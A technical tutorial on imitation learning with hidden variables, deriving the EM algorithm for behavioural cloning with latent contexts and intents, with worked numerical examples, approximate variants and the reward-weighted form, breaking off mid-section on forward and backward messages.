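# Imitation learning with hidden variables: alternating inference and policy updates

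## The problem: an expert who acts on information the learner lacks

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person, an animal or another program. The simplest methods assume that the recordings contain all the information the expert acted on, but recordings often leave some of it out. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. The drivers know the weather forecast and slow down in icy conditions, even when the ice isn't visible. The car's computer never receives the forecast, so its data show fast driving on some mornings and slow driving on others, along what looks like the same road.

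The ice is a hidden (or latent) variable, a quantity that influenced the expert's actions or the environment but is missing from the learner's record. In one family of methods, the learner starts with a rough imitation of the expert, uses it to estimate the hidden variable in each recording, refits the imitation using those estimates, and repeats. These methods follow the pattern of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard statistical tool for data with missing parts.

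### States, actions and cloning

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step *t*, the environment is in a state *s*ₜ, which for a car might include its position and speed. The agent takes an action *a*ₜ, such as a steering angle, and the environment moves to a new state with probability P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory is the sequence (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …), and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the expert. A policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of each action in each state.

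Many agents never observe the full state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, mentions a robot that perceives only what is in its field of view, while the full state includes the position and velocity of everything around it. The robot's observations may therefore lack the Markov property, because earlier observations can contain information that the current one doesn't. A partially observable Markov decision process models this case.

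Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to imitate. It treats each recorded pair of state and action as a labelled example and fits a policy by supervised learning, minimising

L(π) = − Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over all the expert's recorded pairs. A low value means that the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. Where actions are continuous, programmers often have the policy output one action *f*(*s*) and minimise the squared error ‖*a* − *f*(*s*)‖² instead. The approach is old. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count among its first successes ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a neural network with only five units between input and output learned to drive a vehicle from images.

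### Why cloning averages

Write *z* for the hidden variable and π_E(*a* | *s*, *z*) for the expert's policy. The cloned policy receives *s* and not *z*. In each state the loss L is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the frequencies of the recorded actions, and those frequencies pool every value of *z*. With unlimited data, cloning therefore arrives at

π(*a* | *s*) = Σ_z p(*z* | *s*) π_E(*a* | *s*, *z*),

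an average of the expert's policies, weighted by how often each value of *z* occurred when the expert was in that state.

Suppose the drivers go at 80 km/h on a dry road and 40 km/h on ice, and a quarter of the recorded mornings were icy. A policy that minimises L picks 40 km/h at random a quarter of the time, whether or not the road is icy. A policy that minimises squared error instead drives at 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 km/h every time, a speed that no driver chose and that is far too fast for ice.

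Suppose an expert avoids an obstacle by passing on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and let −1 stand for left and +1 for right. If the policy outputs a single number *m*, its expected squared error is ½(*m* + 1)² + ½(*m* − 1)² = *m*² + 1. This is smallest at *m* = 0, so the policy goes straight into the obstacle.

*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports this outcome on a real robot. The robot had to push an object to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the middle, and its 100 demonstrations were split equally between going left and going right. Behavioural cloning with squared error pushed the object forward and failed all 20 trials. The paper's method, which learns how far each situation is from the goal and picks the action that brings it closer, succeeded in 95%. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues,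 2026) reports the same problem with a surgical robot that had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel on either side of a sensitive spot. Trained on 45 demonstrations for each side, a network that output a single prediction averaged the two and never succeeded.

The obstacle problem is easy to solve if the policy outputs a distribution with two peaks, draws one side from it, and sticks to that side. (A policy that draws afresh at every step may swerve left and then right.) This works because either side will do, but the same approach fails in the driving problem. A car that goes slow on a random quarter of mornings matches how often the drivers go slow, yet still goes fast on most of the icy mornings. The learner can choose the hidden variable's value for itself if the variable is only a preference of the expert's, but has to find out the value if it also affects what happens next in the world.

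Averaging causes trouble less often in practice than the robotics literature has tended to suppose. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct behaviours the demonstrations contain for similar situations. The estimate was 1.07 or below for Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block that researchers have long used to test policies with several peaks. It was 1.23 for a simulated kitchen and close to two only for the bowel-grasping data. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared generative policies, which draw each action from a learned distribution, with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Regression fell more than 5% behind on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. When they replaced the generative policy's random draw with the mean of 64 draws, success fell from 97% to 95%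 on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. Averaging should have reduced success far more if the policy had learned two separate peaks.

The formula above still holds wherever the expert's behaviour depends on something the learner cannot see. But a good score on a popular benchmark is weak evidence that a method has recovered a hidden variable, because the benchmark may barely contain one.

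### Who lacks the information

An expert and a learner rarely perceive the same things. Osa and colleagues note that a person usually has much richer senses than a robot, while a robot may record some quantities more accurately and at a higher rate. They describe an expert who walks around an obstacle that the robot cannot detect. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it after the obstacle is gone. The expert can also lack information that the robot has. A person who moves a robot's arm by hand to teach it a grasp may not see what the robot's sensors pick up, and may then give a poor demonstration.

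The most important case here is the one where the expert knows the hidden variable and the learner does not. If the expert doesn't know about the ice either, it can act only on what it has observed so far, such as a skid a minute ago. A learner with the same observations and a memory can copy that behaviour by ordinary cloning, because nothing outside the record influenced the expert's choices. When the expert does know about the ice, its actions depend on that knowledge, so the driver's slowing down is evidence of ice. This dependence makes naive cloning go wrong, but it also allows a learner to infer the hidden variable from the demonstrations.

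### Four kinds of hidden variable

A *context* stays fixed throughout one demonstration, as ice on the road does if it lasts the whole drive. Vuorio and colleagues model the problem as a family of Markov decision processes, one for each value of the context *z*, with transition probabilities P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *z*). Every step of the drive can therefore provide evidence about the same unknown.

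An *intent* can change during a demonstration. In the simulated kitchen above, a robot arm completes several jobs one after another. The data record the positions of the arm and the objects, but not which job the demonstrator intended at each step. This makes inference harder because the learner must infer a whole sequence of intents. With four possible intents and 100 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

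Sometimes the states or actions themselves are missing. When a teacher guides a robot's arm by hand, the robot can record the arm's path but not the motor commands that would have produced it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls learning from states alone "implicit imitation" and treats it as one of the field's main branches.

The last kind is *unrecorded reasoning*. A pupil who works out a sum in their head and writes down only the answer leaves out the part that a learner most needs. Much written text omits reasoning in the same way, which matters for language models, the programs that learn to write by predicting text. The missing steps can be of any length and wording, so nobody can list the possible values as they could list "ice" and "no ice".

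### Methods that do not infer the hidden variable

The obvious remedy is to give the policy a memory. Instead of π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), the learner fits π(*a*ₜ | *s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ), which takes the whole history as input. Santana describes two common ways to do this. One feeds the network the last few observations along with the current one, and the other uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step. A car with memory can respond to how its tyres gripped at the last bend. But the history also includes the learner's own actions, and a cloned policy may wrongly treat its own speed as a sign that the road is dry.

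DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, queries the expert during training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed it to address a different weakness of cloning. A cloned policy that errs slightly drifts into states the expert never visited, where it errs more. If it makes a mistake with probability ε in the expert's states, the extra cost over T steps can grow as T²ε. DAgger first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs that policy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data, retrains on all of it, and repeats. In early rounds the expert may also choose some of the actions. With DAgger, the extra cost grows as uTε, plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches and u is the most that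 one wrong action can add to later costs. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10 and uTε is 0.1 times u. The gain therefore depends on u being small, as it is when the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

Vuorio and colleagues point out that this kind of drift occurs even when nothing is hidden. They add that DAgger also deals with hidden variables, because an expert who knows about the ice can correct a learner that is going too fast on it. However, DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training, so it can't be used with old recordings alone.

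Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the expert's aim from the demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as learning "why" the expert behaves in a certain way, whereas cloning learns "how". The method looks for a reward function, a rule that scores states and actions, that explains the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then improves a policy by trial and error to raise its total reward. This second stage needs an environment to practise in, and the whole process can be slow.

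*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) learns a policy directly, without first recovering the expert's reward function. It trains two networks against each other, the policy and a discriminator. In Santana's account, each round begins by running the current policy to collect new state-action pairs. The discriminator then learns to output D(*s*, *a*), the probability that a pair came from the expert. Finally, the policy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward −ln(1 − D(*s*, *a*)), which is 0.69 when D = 0.5 and 2.30 when D = 0.9. Ideally, the process ends when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's pairs from the expert's.

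Practicing in the real environment helps when something is hidden from the learner. A car that keeps its speed on ice will skid, and because skids are rare in the expert's record, the learner's reward falls. Vuorio and colleagues accept that inverse reinforcement learning can address the problem, but object that it requires reinforcement learning on a reward that keeps changing and that its adversarial training can be unstable.

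### Where the alternating procedure comes from

Alternating between inference and fitting predates its use in imitation learning. In 1970 Leonard Baum, Ted Petrie, George Soules and Norman Weiss published what became the Baum–Welch algorithm for fitting hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and produces a visible signal at each step. The algorithm uses the current model to compute how probable each unseen state is at each step, then re-estimates the model from those probabilities. In 1977 Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin gave the general form in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* and named its two halves the E-step and the M-step.

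Roboticists were already fitting hidden Markov models to recorded movements in the 2000s. In the 2010s, researchers began to include policies and reward functions in the alternating updates. In 2011, Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used EM to group demonstrations by the intention behind them and learn a reward function for each group. In 2017, Roy Fox and colleagues used a gradient-based method related to EM to divide demonstrations into unlabelled sub-tasks and train a neural-network policy for each.

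## Derivation: why inference and policy updates alternate

A learner that knew which mornings were icy could clone one policy from the icy recordings and another from the dry ones. With those two policies, it could compare any recording with each of them and work out how probable ice was that morning. At the start it has neither the hidden variable nor the policies, so EM begins with a rough guess and alternates between inferring the hidden variable and updating the policies. A short proof shows that a full round never makes the recordings less probable under the model, even though each step relies on the other's imperfect estimates.

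### The likelihood of a demonstration

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let π_θ(*a* | *s*, *z*) be a policy that receives the context *z* as an extra input. Write τ for a demonstration (*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*_T). If the context were *z*, the probability of the whole recording would be a product of three kinds of factor, for the start, the actions and the transitions:

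p_θ(τ | *z*) = P(*s*₀ | *z*) ∏ₜ π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*) P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *z*).

The learner doesn't know *z*, so it adds up the possibilities, using a prior p(*z*) for how common each context is:

p_θ(τ) = Σ_z p(*z*) p_θ(τ | *z*).

This is the likelihood of the demonstration. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that maximizes the sum of log p_θ(τ) over all demonstrations.

Ordinary behavioural cloning is the special case with no hidden variables. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) formulates it as maximising a product of start, policy and transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The start and transition terms don't contain θ, so only Σ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) remains, which is the negative of the cloning loss.

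With a hidden context, the logarithm stops at the sum over *z* and can't break up the products inside it. Take a recording of four left turns and one right turn, and two equally common contexts in which the expert goes left with probability *x* and *y*. The log-likelihood is

log[ ½*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + ½*y*⁴(1 − *y*) ],

and its slope with respect to *x* is

[ *x*⁴(1 − *x*) / ( *x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *y*⁴(1 − *y*) ) ] × [ 4/*x* − 1/(1 − *x*) ].

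The right-hand bracket is the slope that cloning would use if the recording were known to come from the *x* context. The left-hand bracket is the posterior probability that it did, which also depends on *y*. The best values of *x* and *y* therefore depend on each other. In a neural network that serves all contexts at once, every weight can be coupled in this way. Solving for *x* would be easy if the posterior were a fixed number, so EM holds the posterior fixed while solving and then recomputes it.

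### The lower bound and its gap

The proof needs a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *q* to *p* is

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ_z *q*(*z*) log[ *q*(*z*) / *p*(*z*) ].

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. This follows from log *u* ≤ *u* − 1, which gives −KL = Σ *q* log(*p*/*q*) ≤ Σ *q* (*p*/*q* − 1) ≤ 0. The divergence depends on the order of the distributions. It is 0.51 when *q* = (0.5, 0.5) and *p* = (0.9, 0.1), and 0.37 when they are swapped.

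Now let *q*(*z*) be any distribution over the contexts of one demonstration. By the definition of conditional probability, p_θ(τ) = p_θ(τ, *z*) / p_θ(*z* | τ) for every *z*, where p_θ(τ, *z*) = p(*z*) p_θ(τ | *z*). Take logarithms, average both sides over *q*, and add and subtract log *q*(*z*):

log p_θ(τ) = Σ_z *q*(*z*) log[ p_θ(τ, *z*) / *q*(*z*) ] + Σ_z *q*(*z*) log[ *q*(*z*) / p_θ(*z* | τ) ].

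The left side didn't change under averaging because it doesn't contain *z*. Call the first sum on the right F(*q*, θ). The second is a KL divergence, so

log p_θ(τ) = F(*q*, θ) + KL( *q* ‖ p_θ(*z* | τ) ).

Since the KL term is never negative, F never exceeds the log-likelihood. Statisticians call F the evidence lower bound, "evidence" being another name for p_θ(τ). Lecture notes often use a shorter derivation. *The EM Algorithm* (Ghahramani and Seidenfeld, 2002), for example, derives the bound from Jensen's inequality, which states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The identity also gives the exact gap between F and the log-likelihood, which the proof below uses.

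### The two steps

The E-step holds θ fixed and chooses *q* to make F as large as possible. The log-likelihood doesn't depend on *q*, so raising F means shrinking the KL term. It reaches zero when *q* equals the posterior:

*q*(*z*) = p(*z*) p_θ(τ | *z*) / Σ_z′ p(*z*′) p_θ(τ | *z*′).

The learner does this for each demonstration τᵢ separately and gets one set of weights *q*ᵢ(*z*) for each.

The M-step holds these weights fixed and changes θ. Inside F the logarithm now acts on p_θ(τ, *z*), a plain product, so it splits into a sum. Dropping every term without θ leaves

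Σᵢ Σ_z *q*ᵢ(*z*) Σₜ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*),

with *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ taken from demonstration *i*. This is behavioural cloning weighted by the posterior. A programmer can make one copy of every demonstration for each possible context, attach the context to the copy as an input, give the copy the weight *q*ᵢ(*z*), and run the usual supervised learning.

Let θ be the old parameters, θ′ the new ones, and *q* the posterior under the old ones. Then, summing over demonstrations,

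log p_θ = F(*q*, θ) ≤ F(*q*, θ′) ≤ log p_θ′.

The equality holds because the E-step closed the gap between F and the log-likelihood. The middle inequality holds because the M-step maximised F, and the last holds because F is a lower bound everywhere. The likelihood of the demonstrations therefore never falls from one round to the next.

*Imitation Learning from Observations* (Wang, Acerbo and colleagues, 2024), which fits policies to recordings of human driving, presents EM as a case of majorise-minimise. This method replaces a function that is hard to minimise with an easier one that equals it at the current point and is never below it. Lowering the easier function from that point then lowers the original by at least as much.

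The proof is about the probability the model assigns to the recordings. It does not show that the inferred contexts correspond to ice and dry road, or that the policy will drive well.

If the learner doesn't know how common the contexts are, it can fit p(*z*) too. The M-step then sets the prior for each context to the average of its weights across demonstrations. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, give this update for a related problem, in which taxi drivers take different routes between the same two places because some passengers want a cheap trip and others a quick one. They fit a reward function for each group instead of a policy, but the weights have the same form. (Their printed formula for the refit adds up weighted probabilities where EM requires weighted log-probabilities.)

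### What happens to the transition probabilities

The environment's transition probabilities appear in the likelihood, but if they are known, they don't need to be fitted. In the M-step they contribute terms such as *q*ᵢ(*z*) log P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *z*), which don't depend on the policy and so drop out. Wang and colleagues use this in their factorisation, where the vehicle's dynamics don't depend on the policy's parameters.

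In the E-step, the transition factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the posterior, and they cancel if the transitions are the same in every context. For example, a driver's preference for one lane over another doesn't change the physics of the car, so only the driver's actions reveal it. If the hidden context is whether the road is icy, it does change the physics, so the transition factors have to stay.

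Suppose a quarter of mornings are icy, and drivers brake before a certain bend on 90% of icy mornings and 20% of dry ones. A recording shows braking. The posterior probability of ice given the braking alone is 0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.225 / 0.375 = 0.6. The recording also shows a skid, which happens after braking 10% of the time on ice and 0.1% of the time on a dry road. Multiplying each term by its skid probability, the transition factor, gives 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.00015) = 0.993. A learner that left out the transition factor would assign ice a probability of only 0.6, and would then train its dry-road policy on a morning that was almost certainly icy. Vuorio and colleagues therefore include both action and transition factors in the posterior for an expert's recording.

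If the transition probabilities depend on the context and are unknown, the learner has to fit a model of them too. The logarithm turns the product of policy and transition probabilities into a sum, so the M-step can separately fit the policy to the weighted actions and the transition model to the weighted transitions.

### Four demonstrations worked through

Suppose there are four demonstrations of five actions each. Every action is left or right, and the demonstrations contain 5, 4, 1 and 0 lefts respectively. There are two contexts, each with a fixed prior of ½. The policy in each context is a single number, the probability of going left, and neither the state nor the transitions matter. The learner's initial estimate of this probability is 0.6 in context 1 and 0.4 in context 2.

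In the E-step, a recording with *n* lefts has probability 0.6ⁿ × 0.4⁵⁻ⁿ in context 1 and 0.4ⁿ × 0.6⁵⁻ⁿ in context 2. The equal priors cancel, so the weight on context 1 is the first probability divided by the sum of both.

| Lefts | Probability in context 1 | Probability in context 2 | Weight on context 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07776 | 0.01024 | 0.884 |
| 4 | 0.05184 | 0.01536 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0.01536 | 0.05184 | 0.229 |
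| 0 | 0.01024 | 0.07776 | 0.116 |

The M-step for context 1 maximises A log *x* + B log(1 − *x*), where A is the weighted number of lefts and B the weighted number of rights. The maximum is at *x* = A / (A + B), the weighted share of lefts. The weights add up to 2 and each demonstration has five actions, so A + B = 10 and

*x* = (5 × 0.884 + 4 × 0.771 + 1 × 0.229 + 0 × 0.116) / 10 = 7.733 / 10 = 0.773.

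For context 2 the weights are 0.116, 0.229, 0.771 and 0.884, which give (0.580 + 0.916 + 0.771) / 10 = 0.227. Two more rounds produce the following.

| Rounds completed | Left, context 1 | Left, context 2 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | −13.034 |
| 1 | 0.773 | 0.227 | −10.315 |
| 2 | 0.892 | 0.108 | −9.278 |
| 3 | 0.899 | 0.101 | −9.271 |

For comparison, cloning without a context would go left half the time, because 10 of the 20 actions are lefts. It would score 20 log ½ = −13.863.

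The first round also shows the gap between the bound F and the log-likelihood opening and closing. After the E-step, both equal −13.034. The M-step raises F to −11.685 and the log-likelihood to −10.315. The log-likelihood rises more because the old weights no longer match the posterior under the new policies, and the KL divergence between them is the gap of 1.370. The next E-step closes the gap by raising F to −10.315.

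The numbers settle at about 0.8996 instead of 0.9, the share of lefts in the two left-leaning recordings. This is because EM still assigns a probability of about 0.001 to the recording with four lefts having come from context 2. The starting values also have to differ, because two contexts that both started at 0.5 would stay equal to each other.

In the example, all the actions in a demonstration had the same weight. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives this rule for a setting where the steps are independent once the context is known. Because the likelihood is for the whole trajectory, every step in it must share the same weights. Weighting each action separately would discard the information in the example, which lies entirely in which actions occurred together. Every left would have weight 0.6 on context 1 and every right 0.4, whichever recording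 it came from. With ten of each, the new probability of left in context 1 would be 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6, so the policy would stay the same.

### Cheaper versions and what they guarantee

Exact EM requires a posterior over every value of the hidden variable and a complete refit in every round. This is easy with two contexts and one number per policy, but often impossible with a large network or a continuous hidden variable. In those cases, researchers replace one or both steps with methods that take less computation.

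**Hard E-step.** The learner keeps only the most probable context for each demonstration and gives it a weight of 1. In the example, the recordings with 5 and 4 lefts go to context 1 and the others to context 2, so the policies reach 0.9 and 0.1 in one round and stay there. This procedure never lowers the joint log-probability of the recordings and their best contexts, max_z log p_θ(τ, *z*). The earlier proof still applies, with *q* restricted to putting all its weight on one context. However, the ordinary likelihood can fall. A hard round that starts from exact EM's answer of 0.8996 moves to 0.9 and lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.00002. The loss is tiny here because the recordings separate cleanly. It is larger when the contexts overlap more, because the hard E-step treats doubtful assignments as certain.

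Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, use a hard E-step to clone experts who behave in several ways. For each trajectory, they try different values of a hidden code, keep the one with which the policy best reproduces the actions, and take a gradient step on the policy with that code. They argue that convergence is guaranteed because both steps reduce the same error. This argument holds when the search covers every code and the gradient step is small enough. For continuous codes, however, they search over random draws from the prior, so a trajectory can end up with a worse code than it had before. They also ignore the prior when choosing a code, so the chosen code may not be the most probable one unless all codes are equally common.

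**Sampled E-step.** The learner draws contexts at random from the posterior and trains on the draws. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) samples a code for the whole task and further codes for its individual steps, then holds the samples fixed while it updates the model. On average, the sampled M-step objective equals the exact one, but a single round can lower the log-likelihood. With one draw per demonstration, the first round of the example has a 3.6% chance of pairing the five-left recording with the no-left recording, and the other two with each other. Both policies then choose left with probability 0.5, and the log-likelihood falls from −13.034 to −13.863. Using more draws per demonstration makes this kind of drop less likely.

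**Partial M-step.** The middle inequality in the proof requires only that F doesn't fall, so the M-step can improve F without maximising it. Dempster, Laird and Rubin called this generalised EM. In the example, moving context 1 from 0.6 to 0.65 instead of 0.773 would still raise the likelihood. This matters for neural networks, which nobody can refit perfectly in each round. The guarantee still holds for a gradient step on all the data if the step is small enough. It can fail for a step on a random batch, because an update that improves the fit to the batch may worsen the fit to the rest of the data.

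With an exact E-step, the first gradient step of the M-step points in the same direction as the gradient of the log-likelihood itself:

∇ log p_θ(τ) = Σ_z p_θ(*z* | τ) ∇ log p_θ(τ, *z*).

Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) prove the corresponding result in *EM-NeSy* for systems that combine a neural network with logical rules. In one of their examples, a program learns to read handwritten digits from labels that state only whether a whole Sudoku grid is valid. If the learner takes only one gradient step per round, EM is therefore the same as ordinary gradient ascent. Alternating is still useful because the E-step can use any inference program, including one that gradients can't pass through, and because a posterior that takes a lot of computation can be reused for several updates of the network. After the first of those updates, the EM direction differs from the ordinary gradient because the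 posterior is out of date.

**Partial E-step.** Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both steps maximise the same function, F. A learner can therefore update the posterior for one demonstration and refit before moving to the next, without ever lowering F. They found that this incremental version converged faster on a mixture-fitting problem. The likelihood may temporarily fall, because F stays below the log-likelihood for demonstrations whose posterior weights are out of date.

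**Inference network.** When the hidden variable is continuous or the dataset is large, a second neural network can learn to output an approximate posterior *q*_φ(*z* | τ) directly from a trajectory, where φ stands for its weights. This is the design of the variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. If the context doesn't affect the start or the transitions, the bound becomes, apart from a constant,

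F = E_q[ Σₜ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*) ] − KL( *q*_φ(*z* | τ) ‖ p(*z*) ),

where E_q is the average over contexts drawn from *q*_φ. The first term rewards contexts that help the policy reproduce the actions. The second penalises posteriors that stray from the prior. In a typical design the network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the program computes *z* = μ + σε from random noise ε, so that gradients can pass through the draw to φ. Training updates θ and φ together, which merges the E-step and M-step into one.

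F = log p_θ(τ) − KL(*q*_φ ‖ posterior) is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood, whatever the network outputs. But the gap no longer closes fully, so an update can raise F while lowering the likelihood, if the KL term shrinks by more than the log-likelihood drops. Training also favours policies whose posteriors the network can approximate easily.

In *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, Morton and Kochenderfer (2017) trained such a model on 50-step stretches of simulated driving, with the driver's style as a context. A recurrent network read each stretch and output a distribution over styles. They averaged the policy term over the steps and multiplied the KL term by a factor λ, which they raised gradually to 0.05. They reported that λ had to be far below 1, because otherwise matching the prior improved the objective more than helping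 the policy did.

Their final λ of 0.05 still gives a valid lower bound, though a looser one than necessary, even though their derivation gives λ = 1. That derivation bounds each action separately, so it subtracts the full KL penalty at every step. But one style covers all 50 steps, so the bound for the whole stretch subtracts the penalty only once. Averaged over the 50 steps, that gives λ = 1/50 = 0.02. Early in training, while λ was below 0.02, the objective was not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

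### The same algebra with reward in place of data

EM also appears in reinforcement learning, where the steps look almost identical but the objective is different. With no expert to imitate, the agent produces its own trajectories, each of which receives a reward R(τ) ≥ 0, and the aim is to maximise the expected reward J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ).

EM can be used to maximize reward by treating success as if it had been observed. *Forward and Backward Bellman equations improve the efficiency of EM algorithm* (2021), on planning for several agents that each see only part of their surroundings, introduces a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" rises in proportion to the expected reward. It treats this variable as the observed data and the states and actions as hidden. Ghadirzadeh, Poklukar and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Evaluation of Deep Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and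 Generative Models*, apply the idea to a robot that shoots a hockey puck. The policy chooses a short code, a separate network turns it into a full sequence of motor commands, and EM raises the log-probability of a high enough reward at the end.

Xu (2025), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, derives the matching identity: log J(θ) equals a lower bound plus a KL divergence. The E-step sets

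*q*(τ) = p_θ(τ) R(τ) / J(θ),

and the M-step maximises the average of log p_θ(τ) under *q*. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) describes such updates as reward-weighted behavioural cloning. Expected reward never falls, by the same argument as before, provided that the E-step is exact.

Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.6 and receives a reward of 1 for left and 0.5 for right. The E-step gives left a weight of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the M-step makes this the new probability of going left. The next round raises it to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.125) = 0.857. The expected reward rises from 0.8 to 0.875 to 0.929, and the policy approaches always going left. In the four-demonstration example, the probability of going left in context 1 stopped near 0.9 because the demonstrators went right once in ten actions. EM for imitation reproduces the expert's poor choices along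 with the good ones, whereas EM for reward gradually eliminates the poor ones.

In imitation, the weights for each demonstration add up to 1 across contexts, so every demonstration has the same total weight. In reinforcement learning, whole trajectories are weighted relative to one another, and a trajectory with no reward gets zero weight. The agent must also collect new trajectories as its policy changes, whereas an imitator can reuse the same demonstrations in every round.

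Many practical versions alter the weights. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an E-step that multiplies the old policy's probability for each action by exp(G/η), where G measures how good the action is and η controls how sharply the weights favour good ones. *Weighted Maximum Likelihood for Controller Tuning* (2022) also exponentiates the reward to get the probability of success. An exponential stays positive when the reward is negative, but it changes the objective from the average reward to the average of its exponential, which favours risky behaviour that occasionally yields a high reward. Xu's own algorithm rescales the rewards in each batch and subtracts their mean, so trajectories with below-average rewards have negative weights. No probability distribution has negative weights, so the proof that expected reward never falls doesn't apply to the algorithm as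 run.

Some methods have both a hidden variable and a reward. In *SOAP-RL*, Ishida and Henriques (2024) train an agent that switches between several sub-policies, and compare the imitation and reinforcement-learning objectives. Both weight the log-probability of each action by the posterior for the hidden sub-policy, and the reinforcement-learning objective also multiplies this by the return.

For a single question, the two uses coincide when the reward is 1 for producing the recorded answer and 0 otherwise. J is then the probability of the recorded answer summed over all the reasoning that could lead to it, which is the likelihood of a demonstration with hidden reasoning. With many questions, the two differ. Imitation adds up a separate log-likelihood for each question, so all questions have equal weight. Xu's objective takes the logarithm of the average over questions, and its exact E-step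 gives a question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time eight times the weight of one it answers correctly 10% of the time.

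## Theory: hidden intents that change over time, and a convergence guarantee

When the hidden intent changes over time, the posterior formula from the last section would need a term for every possible sequence of intents. Two recursions from the Baum–Welch algorithm compute the posterior without summing over every sequence. For one model of changing intents, EM provably approaches the expert's true policy, though the proof requires conditions that are hard to meet or check.

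### The options model

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the options framework for reinforcement learning in 1999. An option is an intent together with the behaviour that carries it out, such as opening a cupboard. *Probabilistic inference for determining options in reinforcement learning* (Daniel, van Hoof and colleagues, 2016) writes the framework as a probabilistic model and uses EM to fit it to demonstrations.

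Write *z*ₜ for the intent at step *t* and K for the number of intents. Each step runs as follows:

1. A termination rule π_b(*b*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ₋₁) decides whether the previous intent ends (*b*ₜ = 1) or continues (*b*ₜ = 0).
2. If it ends, a high-level policy π_hi(*z*ₜ | *s*ₜ) picks the next intent, which may be the same one again. If it continues, *z*ₜ = *z*ₜ₋₁.
3. A low-level policy π_lo(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ) picks the action.

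The environment then moves to the next state with a probability that depends on the state and action but not on the intent. The recording contains the states and actions, but the intents and the moments they end are hidden.

The termination rule lets an intent last for many steps. Daniel and colleagues tested whether this helps in a reinforcement-learning version of their method, where an agent crossed a grid with obstacles. The agent learned more slowly when they made every option end after a single step. In their experience, the difference was larger when the agent's moves had more random outcomes.

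### Forward and backward messages

The E-step doesn't need to list all 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of intents in the kitchen example, because once *z*ₜ is fixed, the steps before *t* provide no further information about the intents and actions after it. A program can therefore summarise everything before a step in a few numbers, do the same for everything after it, and multiply the two summaries.

Let π̄(*z*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ₋₁, *b*ₜ) stand for the rule in step 2 above: it equals π_hi when *b*ₜ = 1, and when *b*ₜ = 0 it gives probability 1 to the old intent. The factor that one step contributes to the probability of the recording is

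h_t(*z*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ, *b*ₜ) = π_b(*b*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ₋₁) π̄(*z*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ₋₁, *b*ₜ) π_lo(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ).

The environment's transition probabilities don't depend on the intent, so they cancel as before.

The forward message α_t covers the steps up to *t*, and the backward message β_t covers the steps after it:

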